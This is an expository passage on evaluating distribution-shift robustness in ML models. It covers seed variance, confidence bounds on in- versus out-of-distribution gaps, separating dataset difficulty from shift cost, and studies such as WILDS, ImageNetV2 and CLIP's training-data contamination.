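In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. So the gap could be about 18 points in one run and 84 in another, with nearly identical ID scores.

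*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research on the same 100 models. The models that did relatively well on the lexical-overlap part of HANS used syntax, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The two groups were also in separate regions of low training loss. This suggests that training can reach two different solutions, and that the average score may not describe either one.

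Variation is usually smaller on ordinary ID tests, but it depends heavily on the dataset. Knopov and Shvai analysed the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT-base that other researchers pretrained separately and then fine-tuned. The standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 0.21 points on MNLI, 0.49 on SST-2 and 6.1 on RTE, so a single run on RTE would provide almost no evidence about a three-point margin.

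Larger models don't always vary less from run to run, either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and BERT-large on the paraphrase dataset MRPC. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The estimated standard deviations on an unlimited supply of similar examples were 0.21 and 2.08. The variation among BERT-base's runs came mostly from which test examples they happened to get right, whereas BERT-large's runs differed in how well they had learned the task.

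To allow for this, a researcher can train the model n times, calculate the gap for each run, and find the mean and standard deviation s of those gaps. The upper bound is then

mean gap + t × s/√n,

where t comes from Student's t distribution. With three runs t is 2.92, so a model with a mean gap of 1.30 points passes a three-point margin only if s is below about one point.

This bound applies only to these two test sets. A claim about similar text in general must also account for sampling error from the choice of examples. Knopov and Shvai leave that error out when they compare two training methods on one benchmark, because an unusually easy set of examples tends to help both methods. The error does not cancel in the gap between ID and OOD scores, because those scores come from different examples.

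Gupta and colleagues did 51 training runs per task. Three runs for each of the 19 models would have made 57, so three of the largest models must have had only one run each, most likely T5-11B, OPT-13B and OPT-6.7B. If so, the result from MNLI to SNLI depends on a single run of T5-11B.

That result would still pass if the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to about 0.95 points. The actual standard deviation seems likely to be within that limit, given how little the MultiBERTs varied on MNLI, but this is a guess about a much larger model and a different test. After seeing large differences between seeds at the default learning rates, Gupta and colleagues guarded against unstable training by trying six rates and keeping the one with the lowest training loss after 1,000 steps.

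The number of runs needed depends on s and on how close the true gap is to the margin. In one comparison that Knopov and Shvai reanalysed, each method had two runs and the margin was 0.01 on a score from 0 to 1. Even if the methods had been identical, the test would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time. Raising that to 80% would have taken about 12 runs per method. Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs, even when their formula gives fewer.

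Rare failures are harder to detect. Knopov and Shvai also studied 1,000 training runs of a small image classifier, a few of which ended with much lower accuracy than the rest. A random sample of ten of these runs has about a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%. For tests such as HANS, where some runs fail outright, reporting every run's score is better than reporting only the mean.

### Taking the best of 19 models

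The model with the smallest measured gap on a split may be the most robust of the 19, but its gap is also more likely than the other models' gaps to have been underestimated by chance.

Suppose all 19 models had a true gap of 3.5 points and each measured gap had a standard error of 0.41. Each model would have an 11% chance of a measured gap of three points or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such gap among the 19 would be about 90%. But the errors are correlated because every model answers the same questions. Between MultiBERTs runs, correctness on individual MNLI pairs had a correlation of 0.66. With that much correlation between the 19 models, the chance would be a little under one half, about four times the chance for one model.

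Choosing the best training run has the same problem. For BERT-base on MRPC, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than the average run on the test set, so their lead on the validation set was almost entirely due to chance.

One remedy is to choose the model on half of the test examples and measure its gap on the other half. Another is to divide the 5% error rate by 19 when claiming that at least one of 19 models has a small gap, which raises the multiplier in the upper bound from 1.645 to 2.79. T5-11B still passes from MNLI to SNLI after this correction, with an upper bound of 2.45 points. It would fail only if shared premises also had their largest possible effect, which would raise the bound to 3.3 points. The claim that all 19 models have a small gap needs no correction, provided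 that each model passes its own test.

Even when sampling error is ruled out, a result for one model may not apply to another. Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa-base has a 4.4-point gap from MNLI to SNLI. With about 9,800 examples in each test, the 90% interval for that gap is roughly 3.5 to 5.3 points, which is entirely above the margin. A study that uses RoBERTa-base therefore has a reason to keep this split, even though T5-11B does well on it.

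### Extra errors and the ratio of error rates

The gap gives the number of extra errors per hundred examples. The ratio of error rates shows how much more often the model is wrong:

error ratio = (100 − OOD accuracy) / (100 − ID accuracy), with both accuracies in percent.

T5-3B's error rate rose from 1.38% on Yelp to 5.20% on IMDB, a ratio of about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 4.2. When the same kind of model was trained on SNLI, its error rate rose from 7.84% on SNLI to 11.13% on mismatched MNLI, a ratio of only 1.4. The two gaps are similar in percentage points, at 3.82 and 3.29.

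Whether the gap or the ratio is more useful depends on the purpose. If every mistake does the same harm, the gap measures the added harm directly. If a company has hired enough people to correct the errors it expects from the ID test, a ratio of 3.8 means it needs almost four times as many. But the ratio becomes unstable when errors are very rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples the error rate but adds only three mistakes per thousand examples.

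A fixed margin in points also becomes more lenient in relative terms as models improve. At 90% ID accuracy, a three-point loss increases errors by 30%. At 98.62%, T5-3B's accuracy on Yelp, the same loss more than triples them. A study of very accurate models should also report the ratio of OOD to ID error rates, or set a limit on it in advance.

### Choosing the margin and the accuracy threshold

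The survey's three-point allowance was meant to account for randomness. Once a confidence interval does that, the margin should reflect only how much loss is acceptable. Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image classifiers for gastrointestinal disease, also uses three points, but gives a practical reason. An endoscopist reviews the classifier's output, so the study treats a difference of fewer than three images per hundred as clinically unimportant. Three points could be far too large a margin for a system whose output nobody checks.

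Showing that a gap is smaller than a strict margin takes a large test. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on both tests, about 1,240 examples in each give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below three points. A one-point margin requires about 11,100 in each, more than the standard MNLI and SNLI tests contain. The number of examples needed grows quickly as the true gap approaches the margin.

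Publishing the interval along with the verdict lets readers apply their own margin. For two learning rates on SST-2, Knopov and Shvai estimated a difference of 0.84 points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The difference is distinguishable from zero and clearly below two points, but the interval narrowly includes one, so the data don't quite show that the difference is below one point.

Whether a model meets the 90% ID threshold is also uncertain, because ID accuracy is an estimate too. GPT-2 scored 90.79% on SST-2, but with 872 sentences the 95% interval runs from about 88.9% to 92.7%, so its true accuracy may be below the threshold. 90% is also harder to reach on some tasks than others, because guessing gets half the answers right with two balanced labels and a third with three. If annotators often disagree about the correct label, even an excellent model may never reach 90%. A better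 threshold would vary by dataset, for example requiring ID accuracy within two points of the best published result. That would still exclude models that have barely learned the task, without ruling out datasets where 90% is unattainable.

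## Does the size of the gap measure the effect of the shift?

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured a gap, but not what caused it. An easy OOD test can offset the accuracy a model loses by training on data from a different distribution, and a hard one can produce a gap even if the training data came from the same distribution as the test.

### Splitting the gap in two

Write A(s,t) for the accuracy of a model trained on dataset s and tested on dataset t. If s is the source and t is the target, the gap is A(s,s) − A(s,t). Subtracting and adding A(t,t), the accuracy of the same kind of model trained on target data, gives

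A(s,s) − A(s,t) = [A(s,s) − A(t,t)] + [A(t,t) − A(s,t)].

A(s,s) − A(t,t) compares two models that are each tested on data like their own training data, so it mostly reflects how much the two datasets differ in difficulty. A(t,t) − A(s,t) compares the two models on the same OOD test. This difference is the effect of the shift, meaning the accuracy a model loses on that test because it was trained on the source data rather than on data like the test.

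Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on SNLI, where it scored 92.13%. Its gap from MNLI to SNLI therefore splits as follows:

91.46 − 90.16 = (91.46 − 92.13) + (92.13 − 90.16)

1.30 = −0.67 + 1.97.

SNLI was slightly easier for this model, so the gap of 1.30 points understates the effect of the shift, which is 1.97 points. That effect is still small. If the two models tend to get the same pairs wrong, its standard error is at most about 0.4 points and its upper bound is 2.6 points, below the survey's three-point margin. This bound doesn't account for variation between training runs, which now affects two models.

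Both versions of T5-11B had the same pretraining, so the 1.97-point gap between them reflects only the difference in fine-tuning data. But SNLI is the larger dataset, so some of the gap may come from its extra examples rather than from the shift.

The difference between gap and cost can be much larger. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented case | A(s,s) | A(s,t) | A(t,t) | Gap | Difficulty | Shift cost |
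|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard tests | 90 | 84 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Easy OOD test | 90 | 89 | 98 | 1 | −8 | 9 |
| Hard OOD test | 90 | 78 | 78.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

On the easy OOD test, the model would pass a rule that allows a three-point gap, although it makes 11 errors per hundred examples and a model trained on target data would make two. On the hard OOD test, it would fail the rule by a wide margin, even though training on target data would hardly reduce its errors.

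### The harder direction may be the cheaper one

Models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI have shown larger gaps than models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. The 2025 study of OPT-30B and OLMo2-32B covered both directions for both models, so its results include every accuracy required by the formula.

| Training data → test data | Model | Gap | Difficulty | Shift cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → SNLI | OPT-30B | 2.2 | −7.1 | 9.3 |
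| SNLI → MNLI | OPT-30B | 10.1 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| MNLI → SNLI | OLMo2-32B | 5.6 | −10.6 | 16.2 |
| SNLI → MNLI | OLMo2-32B | 13.9 | 10.6 | 3.3 |

The order reverses. OPT-30B scored 86.0% on MNLI after training on SNLI, only three points less than after training on MNLI. Its gap was large mainly because it scored so high on SNLI (96.1%). These figures are as imprecise as the gaps they come from, and the reversal may not hold for fully fine-tuned models. The smallest gap from SNLI to MNLI among the survey's 19 models was about 3.3 points, which implies that the shift lowered T5-11B's accuracy by at least 2.6 points in that direction, somewhat more than the 1.97 points from MNLI to SNLI.

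When a paper reports only the gaps in both directions, adding them cancels the difference in difficulty between the two test sets and leaves the total drop caused by the two shifts. RoBERTa-base had gaps of 4.4 and 12.2 points between MNLI and SNLI, so the shifts lowered its score by an average of 8.3 points.

A shift cost can also overstate what a user has lost. A model trained on SNLI can learn shortcuts that work only on SNLI, which raises A(t,t), and with it the shift cost, without making the model any better at inference.

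### How WILDS controls for difficulty

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as from one group of hospitals to another. They wanted shifts that substantially reduce performance, and argue that measuring the reduction requires keeping the test data fixed. In one task, a model trains on photographs from Europe to find heads of wheat, and is tested on photographs from North America. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so a detector could do worse in a new region even if it had trained there.

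Their main options for the in-distribution comparison were:

- **Test-to-test:** train a second model on target data and test it on the same target examples. This measures A(t,t) directly, but a fair comparison needs as much target training data as source training data. None of the ten datasets had enough.
- **Mixed-to-test:** replace part of the source training data with target data, keep the total the same, and test on the target. The model has to fit both kinds of data, so it may score below A(t,t), and the comparison may understate the shift cost.
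- **Train-to-train:** test the original model on held-out source data. This gives the ordinary gap.

The table shows results for nine of the datasets. The tenth, on molecules, uses a random split of the source and target data combined.

| Dataset | Shift | Measure | Comparison | ID | OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | Countries | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
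| FMoW (land use from satellites) | Years and regions | Accuracy in worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 (images of treated cells) | Experimental batches | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellites) | Countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| iWildCam (animal species) | Cameras | F1 averaged over species | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
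| Py150 (code completion) | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | Hospitals | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy in worst group | Average against worst | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon (star ratings) | Reviewers | Accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | Average against 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

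For the four datasets with a mixed-to-test comparison, the difference estimates how much the shift lowers performance. Training on some North American wheat images raised accuracy on the North American test images by 13.7 points, so the difficulty of those images cannot explain that part of the errors.

A train-to-train comparison can serve the same purpose when domains are randomly assigned to training and testing. iWildCam has 323 cameras and Py150 has 8,421 repositories, so random assignment should make the source and target about equally hard. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so a single unusual one could make the test harder. Its 22.9-point gap is therefore weaker evidence of an effect of the shift than the 13.7-point gap for wheat.

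The Amazon figure is even weaker evidence, because it compares an average with the low end of a range. Koh and colleagues illustrate this problem using 25 Yelp test reviews from each reviewer. Accuracy averaged 71.5%, but was 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. If the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%, which accounts for 11.4 of the 15.5 points between the two figures. The 10th-percentile accuracy was also 56.0% for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data. On Amazon, too, the spread across reviewers was similar whether or not the model had trained on their reviews.

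### Datasets that WILDS set aside

Koh and colleagues also describe candidate datasets they left out, mostly because performance showed little or no drop under the shift. In some of these, the shift still hurt performance, but the gap didn't show it.

To test shifts between product categories, they trained BERT to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, a gap of 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the clothing test, so the shift lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. These real results show the same pattern as the invented example of an easy OOD test. For pet supplies, the gap was −1.4 points and the loss from the shift was 2.0 points, though a loss that small could be noise in a test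 of about a thousand reviews. Most other categories showed smaller losses or none, but some of the comparison models had much less training data, which would make the loss look smaller.

Shifts over time gave a similar pattern. A model trained on Yelp reviews from 2006 to 2013 predicted 71.4% of its own training reviews correctly and 76.0% of reviews from 2014 to 2019. A model trained on the later reviews was more accurate in those later years, by about three points at most, so the first model's higher score there doesn't show that the shift helped it. On Amazon, the largest difference between the earlier and later models was 1.1 points.

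Records of police stops in New York showed the opposite, a large disparity between groups but no drop in performance from the shift. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one, and set its threshold so that it found 60% of the weapons overall. Of the Black pedestrians it flagged, 13.5% had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the White pedestrians it flagged. Training on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians, didn't improve the figure for Black pedestrians, which was 13.1%. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. Base rates probably contribute too, because Black people stopped on this suspicion were a fifth as likely as White people to have a weapon, and rare outcomes are harder to flag without many false alarms.

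The evidence for leaving out BDD100K, a set of images from car cameras, is less complete. A model that recognized which of nine kinds of object were present scored 87.1% on mixed images and 89.7% on images not taken in daytime. When it was trained on New York images and tested on California ones, its score fell from 87.9% to 86.9%. These are ordinary gaps, so they don't rule out a hidden drop in performance like the one found for clothing reviews. In the first comparison, the model had also trained on many dark images, since about half its training images were not taken in daytime. Other researchers had found that night images reduced performance when a system had to outline or locate objects. A model can tell that a car is present from its tail lights, but it needs to see more of the car to draw a box around it.

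Koh and colleagues left out a gene regulation dataset despite its large gap because its results were hard to interpret. The model predicts where a protein binds to DNA in a cell type absent from training. For the protein MAX, average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that suits rare outcomes, fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0 on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, so 10.7 points of the 23.3-point gap are due to liver cells being harder to predict, and the other 12.6 are due to the shift. The liver data came from donated tissue and were noisier than data from laboratory cell lines.

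Results for another protein, JUND, show that the difficulty term can also reflect how well a model fits its training data. Averaged over several choices of test cell, the gap was 11.2 points but the shift cost was 19.5. Models averaged 62.4 when trained and tested on a single cell type, and 54.1 when trained and tested on a mixture. A larger model or better input data might therefore raise A(s,s) without changing the test.

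### ImageNet and its replacement test

The most closely studied dispute over difficulty concerns ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, now called ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to select the ones that matched each class. Accuracy should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

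Sampling error on a test of this size is only about one point. The newer models had the most opportunity to be tuned to the original test, yet they lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, so scores inflated by tuning probably don't explain the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that models did not generalize reliably to even that small change.

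They had tried to control for difficulty with the selection frequency, the proportion of workers who picked a photograph as an example of its class. Choosing photographs in three different ways from the same pool produced three test sets:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
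| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets had correct labels, and the models and their training data stayed the same, so the difference of about 14 points in accuracy came only from how the photographs were chosen.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. About ten workers judged each photograph, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. Suppose seven out of ten workers select a photograph from the new pool. Most photographs in that pool were poor examples of their class, so chance probably raised this one's score above its true frequency. An ImageNet photograph with the same score had already passed a quality filter, so its true frequency is likely to be higher. Matching the scores therefore pairs ImageNet photographs with less clear new ones.

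Their simplified model shows how large the error can be. Let true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the new pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and let n workers judge each photograph. After matching, the new test set is a mixture in which the share with the intended distribution is

n / (n + α + β).

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, that share is 71%. The other 29% looks like the unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces the error, but no finite number removes it.

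Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the new one, although the earlier measurements had put the new one slightly ahead. To estimate the effect on accuracy, they reweighted the new photographs to have the original test's mix of selection frequencies:

adjusted accuracy = sum over s of (accuracy on new photographs with frequency s) × (share of original photographs with frequency s).

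This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy. Correcting for that noise with a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. On this estimate, 8.1 of the original 11.7 points came from how the photographs were selected. The remaining 3.6 could reflect other differences between the photographs or some tuning to the original test.

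Part of the drop may also come from the scoring. Many photographs show more than one kind of object, but the test accepts only one answer. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that 23.85% of ImageNetV2 photographs had two valid labels and 24.03% had more than two, and that models were more accurate on photographs with a single label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the higher share of photographs with several valid labels in the new test. That part of the drop can't be added to the 8.1 points, because workers may also have been less likely to select photographs that show several objects.

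The 11.7-point drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 is poor evidence that the models had learned something true only of the original ImageNet, because most of the drop appears when the photographs also become less clear to people. The extra errors still matter to anyone who expects to use the models on such photographs.

### Using people to check the difficulty

Having people take both tests is a direct way to check whether one is harder. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) did this for SQuAD, using new test sets with passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. Average human F1 fell by 0.1 points on the newspaper passages, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. Every model lost accuracy on the new sets, and on two of them the models' losses were much larger than people's. People scored well above the best model on all of the new sets.

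People lost only three points on the Reddit questions, so frequent ambiguity or frequent errors in the reference answers can't explain the models' losses. But the human results don't measure the effect of the shift. Informal writing might be hard for a model even after training on Reddit, and only A(t,t) would show whether it is.

Difficulty for people can also differ from difficulty for models. Recht and colleagues made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and compared people's accuracy on the original and new images that were hardest for models. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, so the new images may have been harder only for models. Selection frequency records what is obvious to people, so it may not measure difficulty for models either.

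Human scores are most useful when they fall as much as the model's. In that case, researchers should check the labels and the clarity of the questions before attributing the drop to the training data. If human scores don't fall, the drop is specific to the model, but it may come from the shift or from material that would be hard for the model even without the shift.

### Changed inputs or a changed rule

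A drop in performance can come partly from changed inputs and partly from a changed relation between inputs and labels, and the two need different remedies. Yu and colleagues describe DISDE, a method by Cai and colleagues that divides the drop between them.

The calculation requires the model's accuracy on each kind of input under both the source's labels and the target's. It moves from source to target in steps, through a shared mix of inputs that are reasonably common in both. The accuracy lost when only the mix changes is due to the changed inputs, and the accuracy lost when only the labels change is due to a changed relation between inputs and labels.

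Take an invented model that predicts whether a house will sell above a given price:

| | Small houses | Large houses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source data | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target data | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy in the source city | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the target city | 95% | 60% |

Accuracy is 92% in the source city and 74% in the target city, a gap of 18 points. On a shared mix of 60% small and 40% large houses, accuracy is 89% with source labels and 81% with target labels. The changed relation between inputs and labels therefore accounts for 8 points of the gap, and the changed inputs account for the other 10. Of those 10 points, 3 come from moving from the source city's mix to the shared mix, and 7 from moving from the shared mix to the target city's mix.

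The answer depends on the chosen mix. The changed relation accounts for 12 points when measured on the target's mix, but only 4 on the source's. Other researchers have used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Here that average is again 8 points for the relation and 10 for the inputs. Any such result should therefore be reported with the method used.

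In the WhyShift benchmark, Liu and colleagues apply this distinction to 22 settings built from tabular data on taxi trips, traffic accidents and the US population. They found that the relation between inputs and labels often changes in tabular data, while Yu and colleagues report that changed inputs dominate in images and text. For tabular data, a model trained to handle a wider range of inputs may therefore still fail, and recording a missing variable could help more.

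These methods do not separate the difficulty of the inputs from the effect of the shift. In the invented example, part of the loss from changed inputs arises because large houses are harder to classify even in the source city. A model trained in the target city might misclassify them just as often. The methods are also hard to apply to text and images, where almost every input is unique and it is difficult to estimate how common similar inputs are in each data source.

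### How much labelled target data each check needs

An ordinary gap needs only a labelled target test. The other checks need more:

| Check | Labelled target data needed beyond the test itself |
|---|---|
| Training on the target | A separate training set, ideally as large as the source's |
| Training on a mixture | Enough to replace part of the source training set |
| Human baseline | No training data, but fresh human answers on samples of both tests |
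| Reweighting by selection frequency | No training data, but many workers' judgements of each example in both tests |
| Dividing the drop by cause | Enough labelled examples of inputs that also occur in the source |

If the target training set is small, a researcher can cut the source set to the same size, as Koh and colleagues did for the police records. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures the effect of the shift on a model trained on little data, which may differ from the effect on a model trained on the full source set.

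Another option is to keep the full source set and train a second model on whatever target data exist. More target data would normally raise the second model's accuracy, so its lead over the source-trained model is a conservative estimate of the accuracy lost to the shift. If a model trained on 5,000 target examples beats one trained on 400,000 source examples by four points, the shift probably lowers accuracy by at least four points. If the target-trained model does worse, the result is inconclusive, because that model may have had too few examples.

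## Why can the same split be a test for one model and not for another?

In 2017, training on MNLI instead of SNLI lowered ESIM's accuracy on SNLI by 26 points. In 2023, the same change lowered T5-11B's accuracy by about two points. The datasets hadn't changed, but T5-11B was far larger and, unlike ESIM, had been pretrained.

A split may fail to test a model's robustness if the model's pretraining data includes text or images like those in the test, or even copies of the test items. Instruction data that includes practice in the task, larger size, or more fine-tuning on the source data can have the same effect. Language models usually differ in several of these ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference closed the gap between accuracy on the source data and on the test split. The clearest experiment comes from vision, where researchers removed one kind of image from the pretraining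 data and retrained the model.

### Sketches and paintings in CLIP's training data

CLIP (2021) is a vision model trained on captioned images from the web. It can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on sketches, paintings and cartoons of the same objects. CLIP does much better, and many researchers took this as evidence that it generalizes to new domains.

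Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP does well on such renditions because it trained on many of them. They started from LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates, and sorted it in three steps:

1. One researcher labelled 19,000 images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs keep fine texture, while sketches and cartoons flatten it. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back counted as ambiguous.
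2. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images. They set strict thresholds, so that on a validation set 98% of the images accepted as natural, and 98% of those accepted as renditions, had the right label.
3. They ran the classifiers on the whole collection and kept about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, leaving out everything else.

They cleaned the test sets the same way, because some of those were mixed too. The classifiers labeled about a tenth of ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, as natural images.

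They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training data (about 57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
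| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained only on natural images scored 17.81% on renditions, compared with 39.58% for the model trained on a random sample. The natural-only model did slightly better on natural images. On most rendition tests, its accuracy was about 0.4 times that of the random-sample model, and this ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

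Replacing some natural images with renditions gives a mixed-to-test comparison like those in WILDS. By that measure, the shift from natural images to renditions lowers CLIP's accuracy by 24.3 points, the difference between the first and third rows. But a researcher who had only the random-sample model would find a gap of −2.6 points and might conclude that CLIP was robust to this shift.

Adding renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, even without the ambiguous images that make up a large part of the random sample. The two mixed datasets lacked those images, as the natural-only dataset did, and their models still did well on renditions. The comparison is limited, however, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appeared in each set. Some of the gain could come from renditions showing objects that are rare among the natural images.

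The model still learned something about renditions from training on natural images. Each rendition test has at least 200 classes, so an accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance. Models that trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests.

### Copies of the test items

Developers often try to deal with overlap by deleting training items that closely match the test items. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes CLIP models trained after removing every image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own images were. Their accuracy did not fall significantly, and they still generalized far better than ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy.

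This result is compatible with the later experiment because the two removed different things. The earlier study deleted near copies of the test sketches but left other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on its filtered dataset and found that at least 6.4% of the images, about 12 million, were still renditions. They call the presence of test items "sample contamination" and the presence of other material from the same domain "domain contamination".

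The same distinction applies to text. Deleting every SNLI pair from a web corpus would remove the answers but leave other photo captions, so the model would still train on text in SNLI's style.

### Test images that the pretrained model already fits

Before any fine-tuning, a model can also handle one image better than another from the same domain. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to divide DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets that each contain several domains. A model is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one.

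CLIP represents both images and texts as vectors. For each test image, Teterwak and colleagues calculated an alignment score before fine-tuning:

alignment = (v_image · v_text) / (‖v_image‖ ‖v_text‖),

where v_text represents a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for the correct class. They dropped images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.4, which often contained the class name in writing. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored below it.

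The table gives the results for CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. The reference model trained on 80% of the images from every domain, including the target, so the difference between the two models' results is roughly how much the shift lowers performance.

| Dataset | CLIPood, in-pretraining | Reference | Cost | CLIPood, out-of-pretraining | Reference | Cost |
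|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 78.9 | 81.6 | 2.7 | 33.9 | 48.8 | 14.9 |
| OfficeHome | 90.9 | 88.5 | −2.4 | 63.9 | 61.9 | −2.0 |
| PACS | 97.7 | 97.8 | 0.1 | 87.2 | 92.9 | 5.7 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 63.5 | 93.4 | 29.9 | 19.9 | 83.2 | 63.3 |
| VLCS | 92.5 | 93.8 | 1.3 | 80.7 | 92.4 | 11.7 |
| Average | 84.7 | 91.0 | 6.3 | 57.1 | 75.8 | 18.7 |

CLIPood's average accuracy was 27.6 points lower on the out-of-pretraining images than on the in-pretraining images. The reference model also lost 15.2 points, so more than half of CLIPood's drop comes from the images being harder. The remaining 12.4 points are additional accuracy lost to the distribution shift. TerraIncognita strongly affects these averages, but the pattern holds without it. On the other four datasets, the shift lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for in-pretraining images and 7.6 points for out-of-pretraining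 images.

The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading, because the score measures how well the model fits an image, not whether similar images were in its pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues measured similarity to the nearest pretraining image separately and found that it predicted accuracy only weakly. In most of the datasets, the object tended to be small in low-scoring images. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the 0.21 cutoff after seeing where accuracy began to rise, which probably sharpens the contrast between the groups. Because the scores come from one pretrained model, another model would divide the same images differently.

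### Words that a language model already knows

In language tasks, even a model's exposure to individual words can change what a split tests. *COGS* (2020) tests compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, by having a model translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, "hedgehog" appears only once, as part of a subject. In the test, it appears in objects, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog".

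That control works for a model trained only on COGS. But T5 was pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text that almost certainly contains sentences with hedgehogs as objects. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) therefore replaced the controlled words with invented ones, such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in C4. T5-base's accuracy on the whole OOD test fell from 83.3% to between 64.2% and 69.2%, depending on how they made up the words.

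Invented words might also be harder in any position. To check this, they wrote a second test that used the controlled words in the same grammatical roles as in training. In another version of the experiment, they replaced each word with a new token with no pretrained representation.

| Controlled words | Accuracy in new roles | Accuracy in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 96.3% | 97.3% |
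| Invented words | 74.0–79.8% | 69.9–78.3% |
| New tokens, random starting values | 36.8% | 79.3% |

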